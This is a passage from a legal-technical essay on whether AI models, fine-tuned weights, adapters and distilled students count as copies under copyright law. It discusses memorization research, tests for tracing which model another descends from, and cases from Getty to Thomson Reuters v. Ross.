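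The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), and there appears to be no judgment yet. If Getty wins, memorization will hardly matter for models imported into Britain. A model would be an infringing copy of every work whose use in training would have infringed copyright had it taken place in Britain, including works that left no trace in the weights.

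### How much of the disagreement is about evidence?

The GEMA and Getty rulings differ mostly because the evidence differed. GEMA showed the lyrics alongside the chatbot's answers, while Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Taylor Wessing concludes that the courts' approaches are comparable and that the cases differ in proof, and MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* also warns against treating them as simple opposites. The Freelance therefore overstates the conflict when it says that the Suno judgment directly contradicts Smith's judgment in Getty.

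Her reasoning also leaves room for a better-prepared claimant, because she accepted that electronic storage in any medium can be copying. A photographer who got Stable Diffusion to reproduce a particular picture could argue that the weights contain it. *Getty* therefore offers little reassurance to a developer whose model reproduces whole novels.

The legal tests also differ somewhat. For the Munich judges it is enough that a user can get the work out of the model, whether the model "stores" the work or "reflects" it. Smith's test is whether the article contains or stores a copy. An English judge faced with the Harry Potter experiment would have to decide whether a file contains a text because anyone can recover the text from it. That question did not arise in *Getty* and won't be decided on appeal, because Getty accepted at trial that the model holds no copies.

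### The derivative-work theory in the United States

American plaintiffs first made a broader claim, that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors argued that Llama could not function without the expression extracted from their books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this claim in November 2023 and called it "nonsensical". Judge William Orrick rejected a similar claim that year in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case brought by illustrators.

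The theory fails because a derivative work must take protected expression from the original, and a list of weights doesn't resemble a novel merely because the novel helped to set them. Judges have treated outputs the same way. As Lemley and Cooper note, the courts in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* (2026) dismissed claims that every output is a derivative work of the training data.

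The illustrators in *Andersen* then amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion itself contains compressed copies of their pictures, quoting the remark by Stability's chief executive about squeezing two billion images into a small file. In August 2024 Orrick allowed their claims for direct infringement and for inducing others to infringe to go forward, but he dismissed their claims about the removal of copyright information. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Orrick decided only that the theory was plausible. The illustrators still have to prove that their pictures are in the model.

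The change in their argument matters more than the procedural result. Experts can test an allegation that a model contains a particular picture, and accepting it would not mean that the model infringes every work its developer used.

### Four competing tests

The Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report on AI training that whether a model's weights are a copy of a work depends on whether they retain substantial protected expression from it. The Office reasoned that weights are stored in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is fixed there too. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case for its view.

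Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann take a similar position in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025). They argue that if a model can generate long passages of a book verbatim, it encodes at least those passages, and that extraction is "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause". In response to the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, they say the picture is blurry in most places and perfectly sharp in a few. They count a passage as memorized if the model's probability of generating it is too high for coincidence, so a passage could qualify even if users would almost never see it.

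Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues doubt that extraction proves a copy. They also argue that the law already distinguishes memorization from copying, and that memorized material is generally generic, functional or weakly protected. Lemley and Cooper reply that researchers have extracted many creative works. They also doubt that US law excludes copies that no audience sees, since courts protect unpublished letters and the statute uses the same definition of a copy for ownership and for infringement. As a matter of policy, however, they would prefer a statute that covered only copies that reach people, and they suggest deleting the word "reproduced" from the current definition.

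Lemley and Cooper, who expect US courts to look for easy extraction, distinguish three classes of work:

- A short prompt makes Llama 3.1 70B generate the first Harry Potter novel, with the same result each time. The model has stored instructions for producing the book, and a court would probably call that a copy.
- Thousands of attempts recover nothing significant from *Sandman Slim*. As far as current methods can show, the model contains no copy of it in a legal sense.
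- Some works come out only occasionally, perhaps after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think there is probably no copy in the model, only ingredients that produce the work when they happen to combine in the right way.

The line between reliable and occasional extraction is blurry because it depends partly on how text is generated from the model. A passage with a probability of only 0.1 percent may still be the most likely continuation. Random sampling would then produce it about once in a thousand attempts, while beam search would often return it on the first.

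The table applies each test to three examples. Some entries are inferences because not every test has an explicit answer for every case.

| Test | Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* in the same model | A passage that appears once in 1,000 random attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich court | Copy | No proof of a copy | Probably a copy, if the match is too long to be chance |
| Copyright Office | Copy | No proof of a copy | Copy, if the weights retain enough protected expression |
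| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Memorized, so in the model | Not shown | Memorized, if chance cannot explain it |
| Lemley and Cooper | Copy | No copy | Probably no copy, unless a method such as beam search returns it reliably |
| Haviv and colleagues | Extraction alone does not show a copy | Extraction alone does not show a copy | Extraction alone does not show a copy |

### Is a text fixed if it appears only sometimes?

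The ingredients argument depends on whether the work is fixed in the model, but the US statute defines "fixed" poorly. Under its literal wording, a work is fixed only if it is embodied "by or under the authority of the author", so no pirated copy could infringe. Courts have ignored this flaw, and Lemley and Cooper look to older technologies for guidance.

In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit found a video game's display fixed even though different players see different pictures, because many of the sights and sounds recur in every play. The player chooses among things that the game already contains. *No Man's Sky* is a harder case because its software generates a planet when the player arrives. Lemley and Cooper think a court would not treat a planet that nobody has visited as already fixed in the game, even though the algorithm that will produce it is fixed.

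Microsoft Word has every letter and spelling rule needed to write the Harry Potter novels, but nobody would say that it contains the novels, because a user can get them out only by typing them in. To open a novel that is already saved on a disk, a user needs only the file name.

One can therefore ask how much information the user must add to get the work. If a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts, picking it out takes about ten yes-or-no answers, since two to the tenth power is roughly 1,000. The chance baselines for novels that Llama 3.1 70B had never seen correspond to 53 to 90 answers. Someone typing the same 50 tokens into Word must supply about 200 characters. By this measure, a passage that can be extracted occasionally is closer to a saved file than to a document not yet written.

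Lemley and Cooper counter that if a prompt yields the passage once and something else 999 times, nobody would say that the model stored the 999 other texts. If it did, a model small enough for one computer would store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems inconsistent to treat the one remaining output differently merely because it infringes. They acknowledge that this argument has a difficulty, since each of the other texts may have a probability of one in 100 million, whereas the model produces the memorized passage about once in every thousand attempts.

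The comparison with temporary copies is also imperfect. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that a cable company made no fixed copy when its equipment held each moment of a programme for about a second before overwriting it. Weights stay unchanged for as long as the file exists, and users of an open-weight model can turn off random token selection. The real dispute is whether the weights contain the work at all, and it is hard to see why the answer should depend on a setting in the separate software that runs the model.

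How easily training data can be extracted from a model is still a workable test for a judge, because experts can measure it and because a model does not become unlawful over a trace that only a laboratory can find. The test's main weakness is that better extraction methods could make a lawful model infringing without any change to its weights, a consequence Lemley and Cooper accept.

### What defences remain if the model is a copy?

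A developer can argue that the copying is trivial, or *de minimis*. This argument is easiest to make when the model has memorized only a little of a work, such as a sentence or a standard copyright notice. Courts also excuse copying that people would hardly notice. One judge held that a film's use of a pinball machine was trivial even though the entire machine, including its artwork, appeared in the background of a scene.

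Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this reasoning to memorized text that users cannot practically reach, because extraction takes a thousand attempts or the company's filters block it. No court has yet done so. Lemley and Cooper cite an empirical study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz, which found that the defence usually fails. The defence would also be of little help to a developer whose model produces most of a novel from one prompt.

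Developers can also argue that nobody chose to make the copy. Some US decisions require a deliberate act for direct infringement, and developers do not decide which books a model will memorize. The Munich court rejected a version of this argument in both cases because, it reasoned, the companies had caused the memorization by selecting the data and designing the models.

Fair use is the more important defence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that the trained models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books and still held that training was fair use. The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library, and the parties settled before an appeals court reviewed the decision.

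Two days later Chhabria also found fair use in *Kadrey*, but mainly because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of market harm. Their expert could not get any version of Llama to generate more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, and Chhabria concluded that nobody could use the model to read them. This fits the later results for *Sandman Slim*. An author whose whole novel can be extracted from a model could make a much stronger argument that the model replaces the book. A Delaware judge rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where the trained tool competed with the source of its data.

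Lemley and Cooper think a copy inside a model could be fair use for the same reasons as the copies made for training, especially if the model never outputs it and it only influences new text. The one difference they see is that a company usually sells its model, or access to it, but not its dataset. Commercial purpose has weighed more heavily against fair use since the Supreme Court's *Warhol v. Goldsmith* decision in 2023.

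Market harm is also in dispute. The Copyright Office argued in its 2025 report that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them infringes. Lemley and Cooper reply that existing cases reject this theory. They cite *Connectix*, where the Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony might lose sales to a legitimate competitor.

The Munich court had to apply American law to Suno's training in the United States, and it rejected fair use. It stressed that, unlike in the American cases, the model could generate music substantially similar to the originals, and it counted the unlawful source of the recordings against Suno. A US judge need not agree, but the court's reasoning suggests that under the easy-extraction test, evidence proving that a model contains a copy also makes it harder for the developer to argue that the copy is trivial or fair.

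## Are fine-tuned models and weight deltas copies of the base model?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and publish the result. The base model's developer may object that the new file copies the old one. Whether copyright law supports that objection depends on what the new file contains and whether anyone owns a copyright in the base weights.

### Three ways to store the same change

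Fine-tuned weights equal the base weights plus a delta, which is the amount that training changed each weight. If training moves a weight from 0.100 to 0.102, a full checkpoint (a saved file of the whole fine-tuned model) stores 0.102, while a weight delta stores 0.002. Both files hold one number for every weight, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes up 16,777,216 numbers in either file.

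An adapter is much smaller because it can represent only certain changes. In LoRA, the developer freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, whose product is the delta. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many as the full matrix. The 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes BTL-3 as a rank-32 adapter for the model Qwen3.6-27B. At that rank, the adapter would need about 1.6 percent as many numbers as a full matrix of this size.

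Software can run an adapter without changing the base file by passing each input through the base matrix and the adapter separately, then adding the results. It can also add the product of the adapter's thin matrices to the base weights and save a full checkpoint. Apart from rounding, the outputs are the same, but the full checkpoint incorporates the base weights and the adapter file does not.

### Checkpoints and deltas, if the base is protected

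Most scholars doubt that copyright protects weights. Suppose, though, that a court held Llama's weights to be Meta's work.

A full checkpoint would then be Meta's easiest case, because fine-tuning often changes the weights very little. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared samples of the weights in Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned model, with those in its base, Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when two long lists of weights are unrelated, was 0.9998. If the two lists have the same overall size, the delta is about 2 percent as large as the weights it changes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

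A checkpoint fine-tuned from Meta's weights can be a copy of them even if few of its numbers match exactly, just as a photograph with every pixel brightened by 2 percent is still a copy of the original. The fine-tuner's effort is no defence either, since an unauthorized translation infringes no matter how hard the translator worked.

Heavier training makes the answer less certain. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studies Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta used for the original. With enough further training, a checkpoint might stop being substantially similar to its base, as a copied manuscript can become a different book after enough rewriting. No court has said how to measure substantial similarity between sets of weights, and an ordinary observer cannot judge it by looking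 at billions of numbers.

A weight delta leaves out the base weights, in which Meta would claim copyright. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers it approved. The teams behind Alpaca and a similar early chatbot, Vicuna, published deltas, and users who had the original weights added the two files together. The practice became less common after Meta let people redistribute modified versions of Llama 2 later that year.

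A delta lists changes to a model's weights, much like a list of corrections to a book. A weight that rose by 0.002 could have started at 0.1 or 0.7, so nobody can work out the base model from an ordinary delta. Under the statute, a file can be a copy even if people need a machine to perceive the work in it, but to perceive the base model from a delta, they would need the base model itself.

This reasoning fails if someone abuses the format, for example by subtracting an unrelated public model from Llama and publishing the difference. Anyone could then add the difference to the public model and recover Llama without getting anything from Meta, so the file would be a disguised copy whatever its maker called it. A sensible test is whether the file lets someone recover the base model without already having it.

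### Adapters and two cases about video games

An adapter contains none of the base model's weights. Meta would be left to argue that an adapter is a derivative work because its maker built it for Llama and it does nothing without Llama. Two decisions about video game add-ons support different answers to that argument.

The Ninth Circuit's *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that players plugged in between a game cartridge and the Nintendo console. It replaced single bytes of data on their way to the console, which let a player change up to three features of a game, for example by giving the character more lives. The data on the cartridge stayed the same, and the effects were temporary.

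The judges held that the altered displays were not derivative works, because a derivative work must incorporate the original in some concrete or permanent form. They also noted that the Game Genie was "useless by itself" and did not reduce demand for Nintendo's cartridges. They distinguished an earlier case, *Midway v. Artic*, about a chip that sped up the arcade game Galaxian, because that chip copied much of the original chip and replaced it.

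Six years later, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the seller of an add-on in *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (1998). Players of Duke Nukem 3D had made their own levels with an editor that came with the game, and Micro Star sold 300 of these levels on a CD. Each level file specified which pictures from the game's art library to display and where, but contained none of the pictures.

Judge Alex Kozinski found that the levels probably infringed anyway. They had a permanent form, because each file described a display in exact detail, as sheet music describes a melody. They also used protected expression, since the new levels were in effect sequels to the story of Duke Nukem, a commando who fights aliens in a ruined Los Angeles.

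An adapter has features of both products. Its maker stores it permanently, and it works only with the base model, as the levels worked only with the game. But like the other product, it can run without altering the base file, and it is useless to anyone who doesn't have the base.

The level files in *Micro Star* infringed because they continued Duke Nukem's story. Their dependence on the game was not enough by itself, since the Game Genie in *Galoob* also depended on Nintendo's games and did not infringe. Kozinski explained in a footnote that the level files would not have incorporated Duke Nukem's protected expression if another game could have used them to tell a story about a mousy man killing saltshakers in a maze. Even if Llama's weights are a literary work, they have no hero or plot for an adapter to continue. *Galoob* is therefore the closer precedent, and an adapter on its own probably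 would not infringe Meta's copyright.

Bracha (2024) argues that courts can reject copyright owners' broad derivative-work claims against generative AI by requiring a derivative work to incorporate expression from the original and by applying the substantial similarity test firmly. An adapter would have trouble meeting either requirement.

Meta would have better claims over what people do before and after they share an adapter than over the sharing itself. Training an adapter requires a copy of the base model, so the trainer needs permission for that copy. A user who merges the adapter into Llama and uploads the result distributes most of Llama's weights, which puts him in the position of the company that sold the Galaxian chip. The adapter's maker might be liable for contributing to that upload, but supplying an add-on is not enough if its users do nothing unlawful. In *Galoob*, the judges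 thought families playing at home would have been making fair use in any case.

### If nobody owns the base weights

Without a copyright in the base weights, Meta could not use copyright to stop anyone from publishing a checkpoint, a delta or an adapter. The fine-tuner would usually have no copyright in the new weights either. Publishing the files could then infringe copyright only in other people's work contained in them.

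A fine-tuned checkpoint keeps much of what the base model memorized. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, a lightly fine-tuned version probably does too, and a fine-tuner who publishes it could face a copyright claim over a book they never used. An ordinary delta or adapter does not contain that text, which remains in the base model.

Deltas and adapters can, however, memorize the fine-tuner's own training data. Their size does not rule this out. A rank-16 adapter for 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 34 megabytes, far more than the text of a novel.

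*Micro Star* may matter more to the owners of fictional characters than to AI developers. A post on the legal blog IPKat, *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright*, describes fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL that draw in the style of the Tintin comics. An adapter that does this might put Tintin in new adventures without containing any picture from the comics, just as the Duke Nukem levels in *Micro Star* contained no artwork. The comparison is imperfect because a level file determines one display in detail, whereas an adapter can help produce any number of pictures.

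### Fine-tuning on one author can bring back another

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce memorized books that it previously would not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write book passages of 300 to 500 words from summaries generated by GPT-4o. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's books, then gave them summaries of passages from books by 32 other authors and generated 100 versions of each passage.

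They measured the share of a book's words that fell within exact matches of at least five words, excluding phrases that appeared in the summaries. GPT-4o averaged 7.4 percent before this fine-tuning, and no match was longer than 26 words. After the Murakami training, the three models averaged 48.5 percent. Some books reached 85 to 90 percent, and the longest matches exceeded 460 words.

The percentages overstate how complete the recall was. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and with a hundred attempts per passage, short phrases have many chances to match. The researchers' controls produced far fewer matches by chance than they found in their results, but the long matches are much better evidence of recall. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

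The text of *Coraline* must have come from the original training, because Murakami's books don't contain it. Other experiments support this. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. The researchers suggest that Woolf's novels worked because the models had almost certainly seen them in their original training.

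Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct check, because Meta has published both the base model and a version it trained further to follow instructions. The base model reproduced up to 92 percent of a book by the same measure. The instruction-following version reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised the figures to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Meta's further training had therefore made the books harder to extract without removing them from the weights.

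This is awkward for the easy-extraction test that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt. A fine-tuned checkpoint could be a copy of a novel even though the original checkpoint was not and the fine-tuner added none of the novel's text. Likewise, an adapter trained on Murakami's work might contain nothing from *Coraline* but still make the base model reproduce it.

Liu and colleagues, who include the Columbia law professor Jane Ginsburg, argue that their results also weaken the fair use defence. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no such evidence, and in the earlier Google Books litigation the court treated Google's security measures as significant. But the researchers needed the books to write the summaries and identify the outputs that matched. A reader without the book could do neither, so the experiment is stronger evidence of what the weights contain than of lost sales.

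### Proving that one model descends from another

A developer who sues over a checkpoint must show that it came from the developer's model. The checkpoint's documentation often doesn't identify its source. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent model.

An expert who has both weight files can compare the order of the units in each layer. If two models were trained from different random starts, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning generally leaves each unit where it was. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model to a similar unit in the other and check whether the positions agree. The test gives a p-value, the probability of agreement at least that close if the models were independent.

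Of the 210 pairs drawn from 21 models, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values, including pairs with Llemma. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2 70B.

A dishonest fine-tuner can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which does not change the model's answers. A second test by the same researchers realigns the units first, so it withstands shuffling. It can also show which layers of one model came from another, but its p-values are not exact. Showing that one model descends from another does not prove infringement, because a test may detect a model's origin after training has changed most of what a copyright would cover.

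Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is quicker, since it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a file that may be 15 gigabytes long. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their benchmark and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false positive rate could be almost 3 percent. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

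*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight tests did not reliably distinguish models of unrelated origin from models in the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. The paper's measure, which tracks the overall size of the weights from layer to layer, separated these groups better. For copyright, though, a similarity that suggests two models belong to the same series does not show that one repeats the other's weights.

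A high similarity score between two models' weights means little without a baseline from unrelated models. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI accused the Korean company Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. KoreaTechDesk reports that his evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between the two models' layer-normalization weights. These weights are scaling factors, usually positive and similar in size, so even unrelated sets can score high. If two unrelated sets each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity will be about 97 percent. Upstage rejected the accusation and held a public verification meeting.

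If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders have to work from the model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the same random prompts and counted how often their next tokens agreed, using unrelated models as a baseline. On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in all, 90 to 95 percent of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The remaining 5 to 10 percent of false matches is a high error rate for a lawsuit, and it would rise if fewer of the tested models were really derived.

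Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, instead rely on models' tendency to memorize recent training data better than older data. They check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts used later in the owner's model's training. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The owner must have a record of the training data's order, which should be random. They also warn that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

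In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, introduced Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model. Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that hosts models, so its critics objected mainly to the secrecy.

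A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base model. If Cursor had not had a licence, that figure would not have settled a copyright claim. A court would have had to compare the two models' weights, and the plaintiff could have asked the judge to order Cursor to produce its own.

Comparing weights does not help detect distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two models as independent.

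## Is a distilled model a copy of its teacher?

A student model can behave very much like its teacher without receiving any of its weights, but under US law it is hardly ever a copy of the teacher. The developer may still have copied somebody's text while training it, and most of the hard questions are about that text.

### How the student learns

The developer first needs a set of prompts for the teacher to answer. The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca used about 52,000 prompts and paid OpenAI less than $500 for the answers. The developer then trains the student on the prompts and answers, adjusting its weights to bring its responses closer to the teacher's.

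The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token, the divergence is

D = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three tokens can follow "The dog barked at the".

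| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| mailman | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Divergence from the teacher | | 0.277 | 0.012 |

Before training, "cat" adds 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.416, to the divergence. "Mailman" adds nothing, because both models give it the same probability, and "moon" adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or −0.139. Training lowers the average of this sum over every position in every answer.

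A customer who sees only the teacher's answers can also distill it, because the answers are samples from its probabilities. If the teacher completed the sentence 1,000 times, about 600 of the answers would be "cat" and about 100 would be "moon", and a student trained to predict the answers would do best by matching those shares. But each answer shows only one token at each position, so the customer needs many more answers than someone who can see the probabilities.

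Someone who has the teacher's weights can see the probability of every token, and can also train the student to match the values inside the teacher's layers. This kind of distillation requires a copy of the model file, so a developer with a copyright in the weights could object to that copy, though not to the student.

### What the student takes

Distillation produces a new set of weights. The distilled model, or student, may have a different architecture from the teacher and a tenth as many weights. If it starts from random values, its weights will be no more similar to the teacher's than to any unrelated model's. The teacher's developer would therefore lose on substantial similarity even if a court held that weights were protected.

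Some distilled models start from existing weights instead of random values. Hugging Face built DistilBERT in 2019 by taking every other layer of BERT, a Google language model, and training the result to match the original. A student like that begins as a partial copy, so it raises the same questions as a fine-tuned checkpoint. The starting weights can also come from a different company than the teacher. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained versions of Llama and Qwen on about 800,000 examples generated by its R1 model. The Llama versions imitate R1, but any claim over their starting weights would be Meta's.

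The student does behave like its teacher. It solves similar problems, makes some of the same mistakes and often picks up the same tone. Altai's second team and World Programming also reproduced what a rival's program did, and courts held that this did not infringe copyright. A teacher's developer might prefer the broader protection in *Whelan*, but the court there compared the internal organization of two programs, and a student develops its own.

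Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, compares a distiller to someone who attends all of a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and builds a condensed course from them. He concludes that distillation copies behaviour rather than text. That is true of the finished student model, but the developer made it by saving the teacher's answers word for word and training on them, so those answers need separate treatment.

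### Who owns the teacher's answers?

Under the Copyright Office's approach, most chatbot answers have no human author, so in the United States nobody owns them. The provider's staff shaped the model but did not choose the words of any particular answer. Karim likewise concludes from *Thaler* that training on unprotected outputs does not infringe, "at least under traditional doctrine."

The provider would have a weak copyright claim even if courts relaxed the authorship requirement. Suppose Jason Allen wins his case and a person who writes detailed enough prompts becomes the author of the result. In distillation the distiller writes the prompts, so the distiller would be the author. Many providers also assign any rights in the output to the user. Henderson and Lemley point out the tension between disclaiming ownership of the answers and forbidding customers to use them to build a competing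 model. That prohibition may or may not be enforceable as a contract term, but a company can't easily sue for copyright infringement over text after assigning away its rights.

Distillers sometimes use answers that other people collected. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The users had written the prompts, and a long or inventive prompt can qualify for copyright, so the most likely copyright claimants were the users rather than OpenAI.

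The result could differ under British law because Section 9(3) treats the person who made the arrangements for a work without a human author as its author. For a chatbot's answer, that person could be the provider, which built the model, or the user, who asked the question. A provider that wanted to rely on the rule would have to keep the output rights it now usually assigns to users, and it would face the same originality problem as a developer claiming copyright in weights.

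A provider does own text that its employees wrote, such as the hidden instructions that many companies add before a customer's prompt, or the sample conversations they use in training. If the teacher repeats a long passage of that text and the distiller copies it, the provider has an ordinary copyright claim over the passage. The provider could also plant a distinctive paragraph and check whether a rival's model reproduces it. In *Feist*, four subscribers that Rural Telephone had invented for its directory also appeared in Feist's. They helped to prove copying, but Rural lost because the listings as a whole were unprotected. A planted paragraph in a student's output would likewise be good evidence of distillation, but it would not give the provider any rights in the teacher's other answers.

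### When the answer contains somebody else's book

Suppose a distiller asks the teacher about the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, and the teacher recites two pages, which end up in the distiller's dataset. The provider's assignment of output rights doesn't cover those pages, because the provider never had any rights in the novel. It also doesn't matter that the distiller copied from a model instead of the book, or didn't recognize the passage, because US copyright infringement does not require intent. The distiller would have to argue fair use, like any other company that trains on books.

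It is harder to say whether the two pages end up in the student's weights. The student's small errors in imitating the teacher add up over a long passage. If the teacher gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99 percent, random sampling reproduces the passage about 60 percent of the time. A student that gives each token 95 percent reproduces it only about 8 percent of the time. Distillation can therefore make memorized text look much rarer than it is. With greedy decoding, both models would reproduce the passage on every run.

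The prompts used in distillation strongly affect which texts the student can learn. A student trained on a million of the teacher's answers about cooking has little chance to learn the text of a novel. A student distilled using the teacher's weights and a collection of books can learn the text of those books, but then the books themselves are in the dataset and the teacher hardly matters. If the student can reproduce a long passage, the Munich court's reasoning would apply to it as it did to OpenAI's models, however it learned the passage.

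### Rebuilding the weights from the answers

Researchers can sometimes work out a model's weights by querying it. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues on reconstructing models in this way. For example, a simple model might score an input of two numbers, x and y, by calculating 2x − y + 0.5, then convert the score to a probability. An outsider who knows the form of the calculation but not its three constants can recover the score from the probability. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give scores of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the first score from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

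Nobody can recover a whole language model's weights from its responses, because its layers are too tangled, but researchers have recovered a single layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer turns an internal list of one or two thousand numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only one or two thousand independent ways, and with enough responses the researchers could work them out. They recovered the layer up to a mathematical transformation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services reveal.

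Using queries to recover a layer of the teacher's weights is the only kind of querying that could produce a copy of them. If a court held that weights were protected, it should not matter that the copier had never downloaded the file, just as someone who writes down a song by ear has copied the song. The recovered layer differs from the original by an unknown transformation, which could change every number and complicate the comparison, but an expert with both files could undo it. A copier could also argue fair use, as Accolade did in *Sega*. If weights have no author, copyright law does not prohibit recovering them.

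### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, in the first decision by a US appeals court on copying for AI training. It is the closest appellate decision on training a competitor with someone else's material, but it concerns text that people wrote.

The facts come from Judge Montgomery-Reeves's 2026 opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to find court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarizes. They aim to keep a headnote within 800 characters and generally follow the court's language. Ross's search engine took a question in plain English and, without writing any text of its own, returned passages from about ten million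 court opinions, which anyone may copy.

To train its model, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The model therefore learned to match questions with passages much as Westlaw's editors had done, which is close to distillation with the editors as the teacher.

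Thomson Reuters sued over the text of the headnotes. Ross's expert found 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions and differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the District of Delaware, compared the texts himself and held in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes. The Third Circuit then took up whether the material was original and whether Ross's use was fair.

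#### Were the headnotes protected?

Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to qualify for copyright. The judges disagreed because the editors had to decide which point each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point briefly and accurately. These decisions showed the "creative spark" that copyright requires (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was verbatim (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

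Ross's merger defence also failed. Bibas dismissed it along with several others, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, and it failed again on appeal. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), published by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work widely read, Dave Hansen argues that the court got merger wrong.

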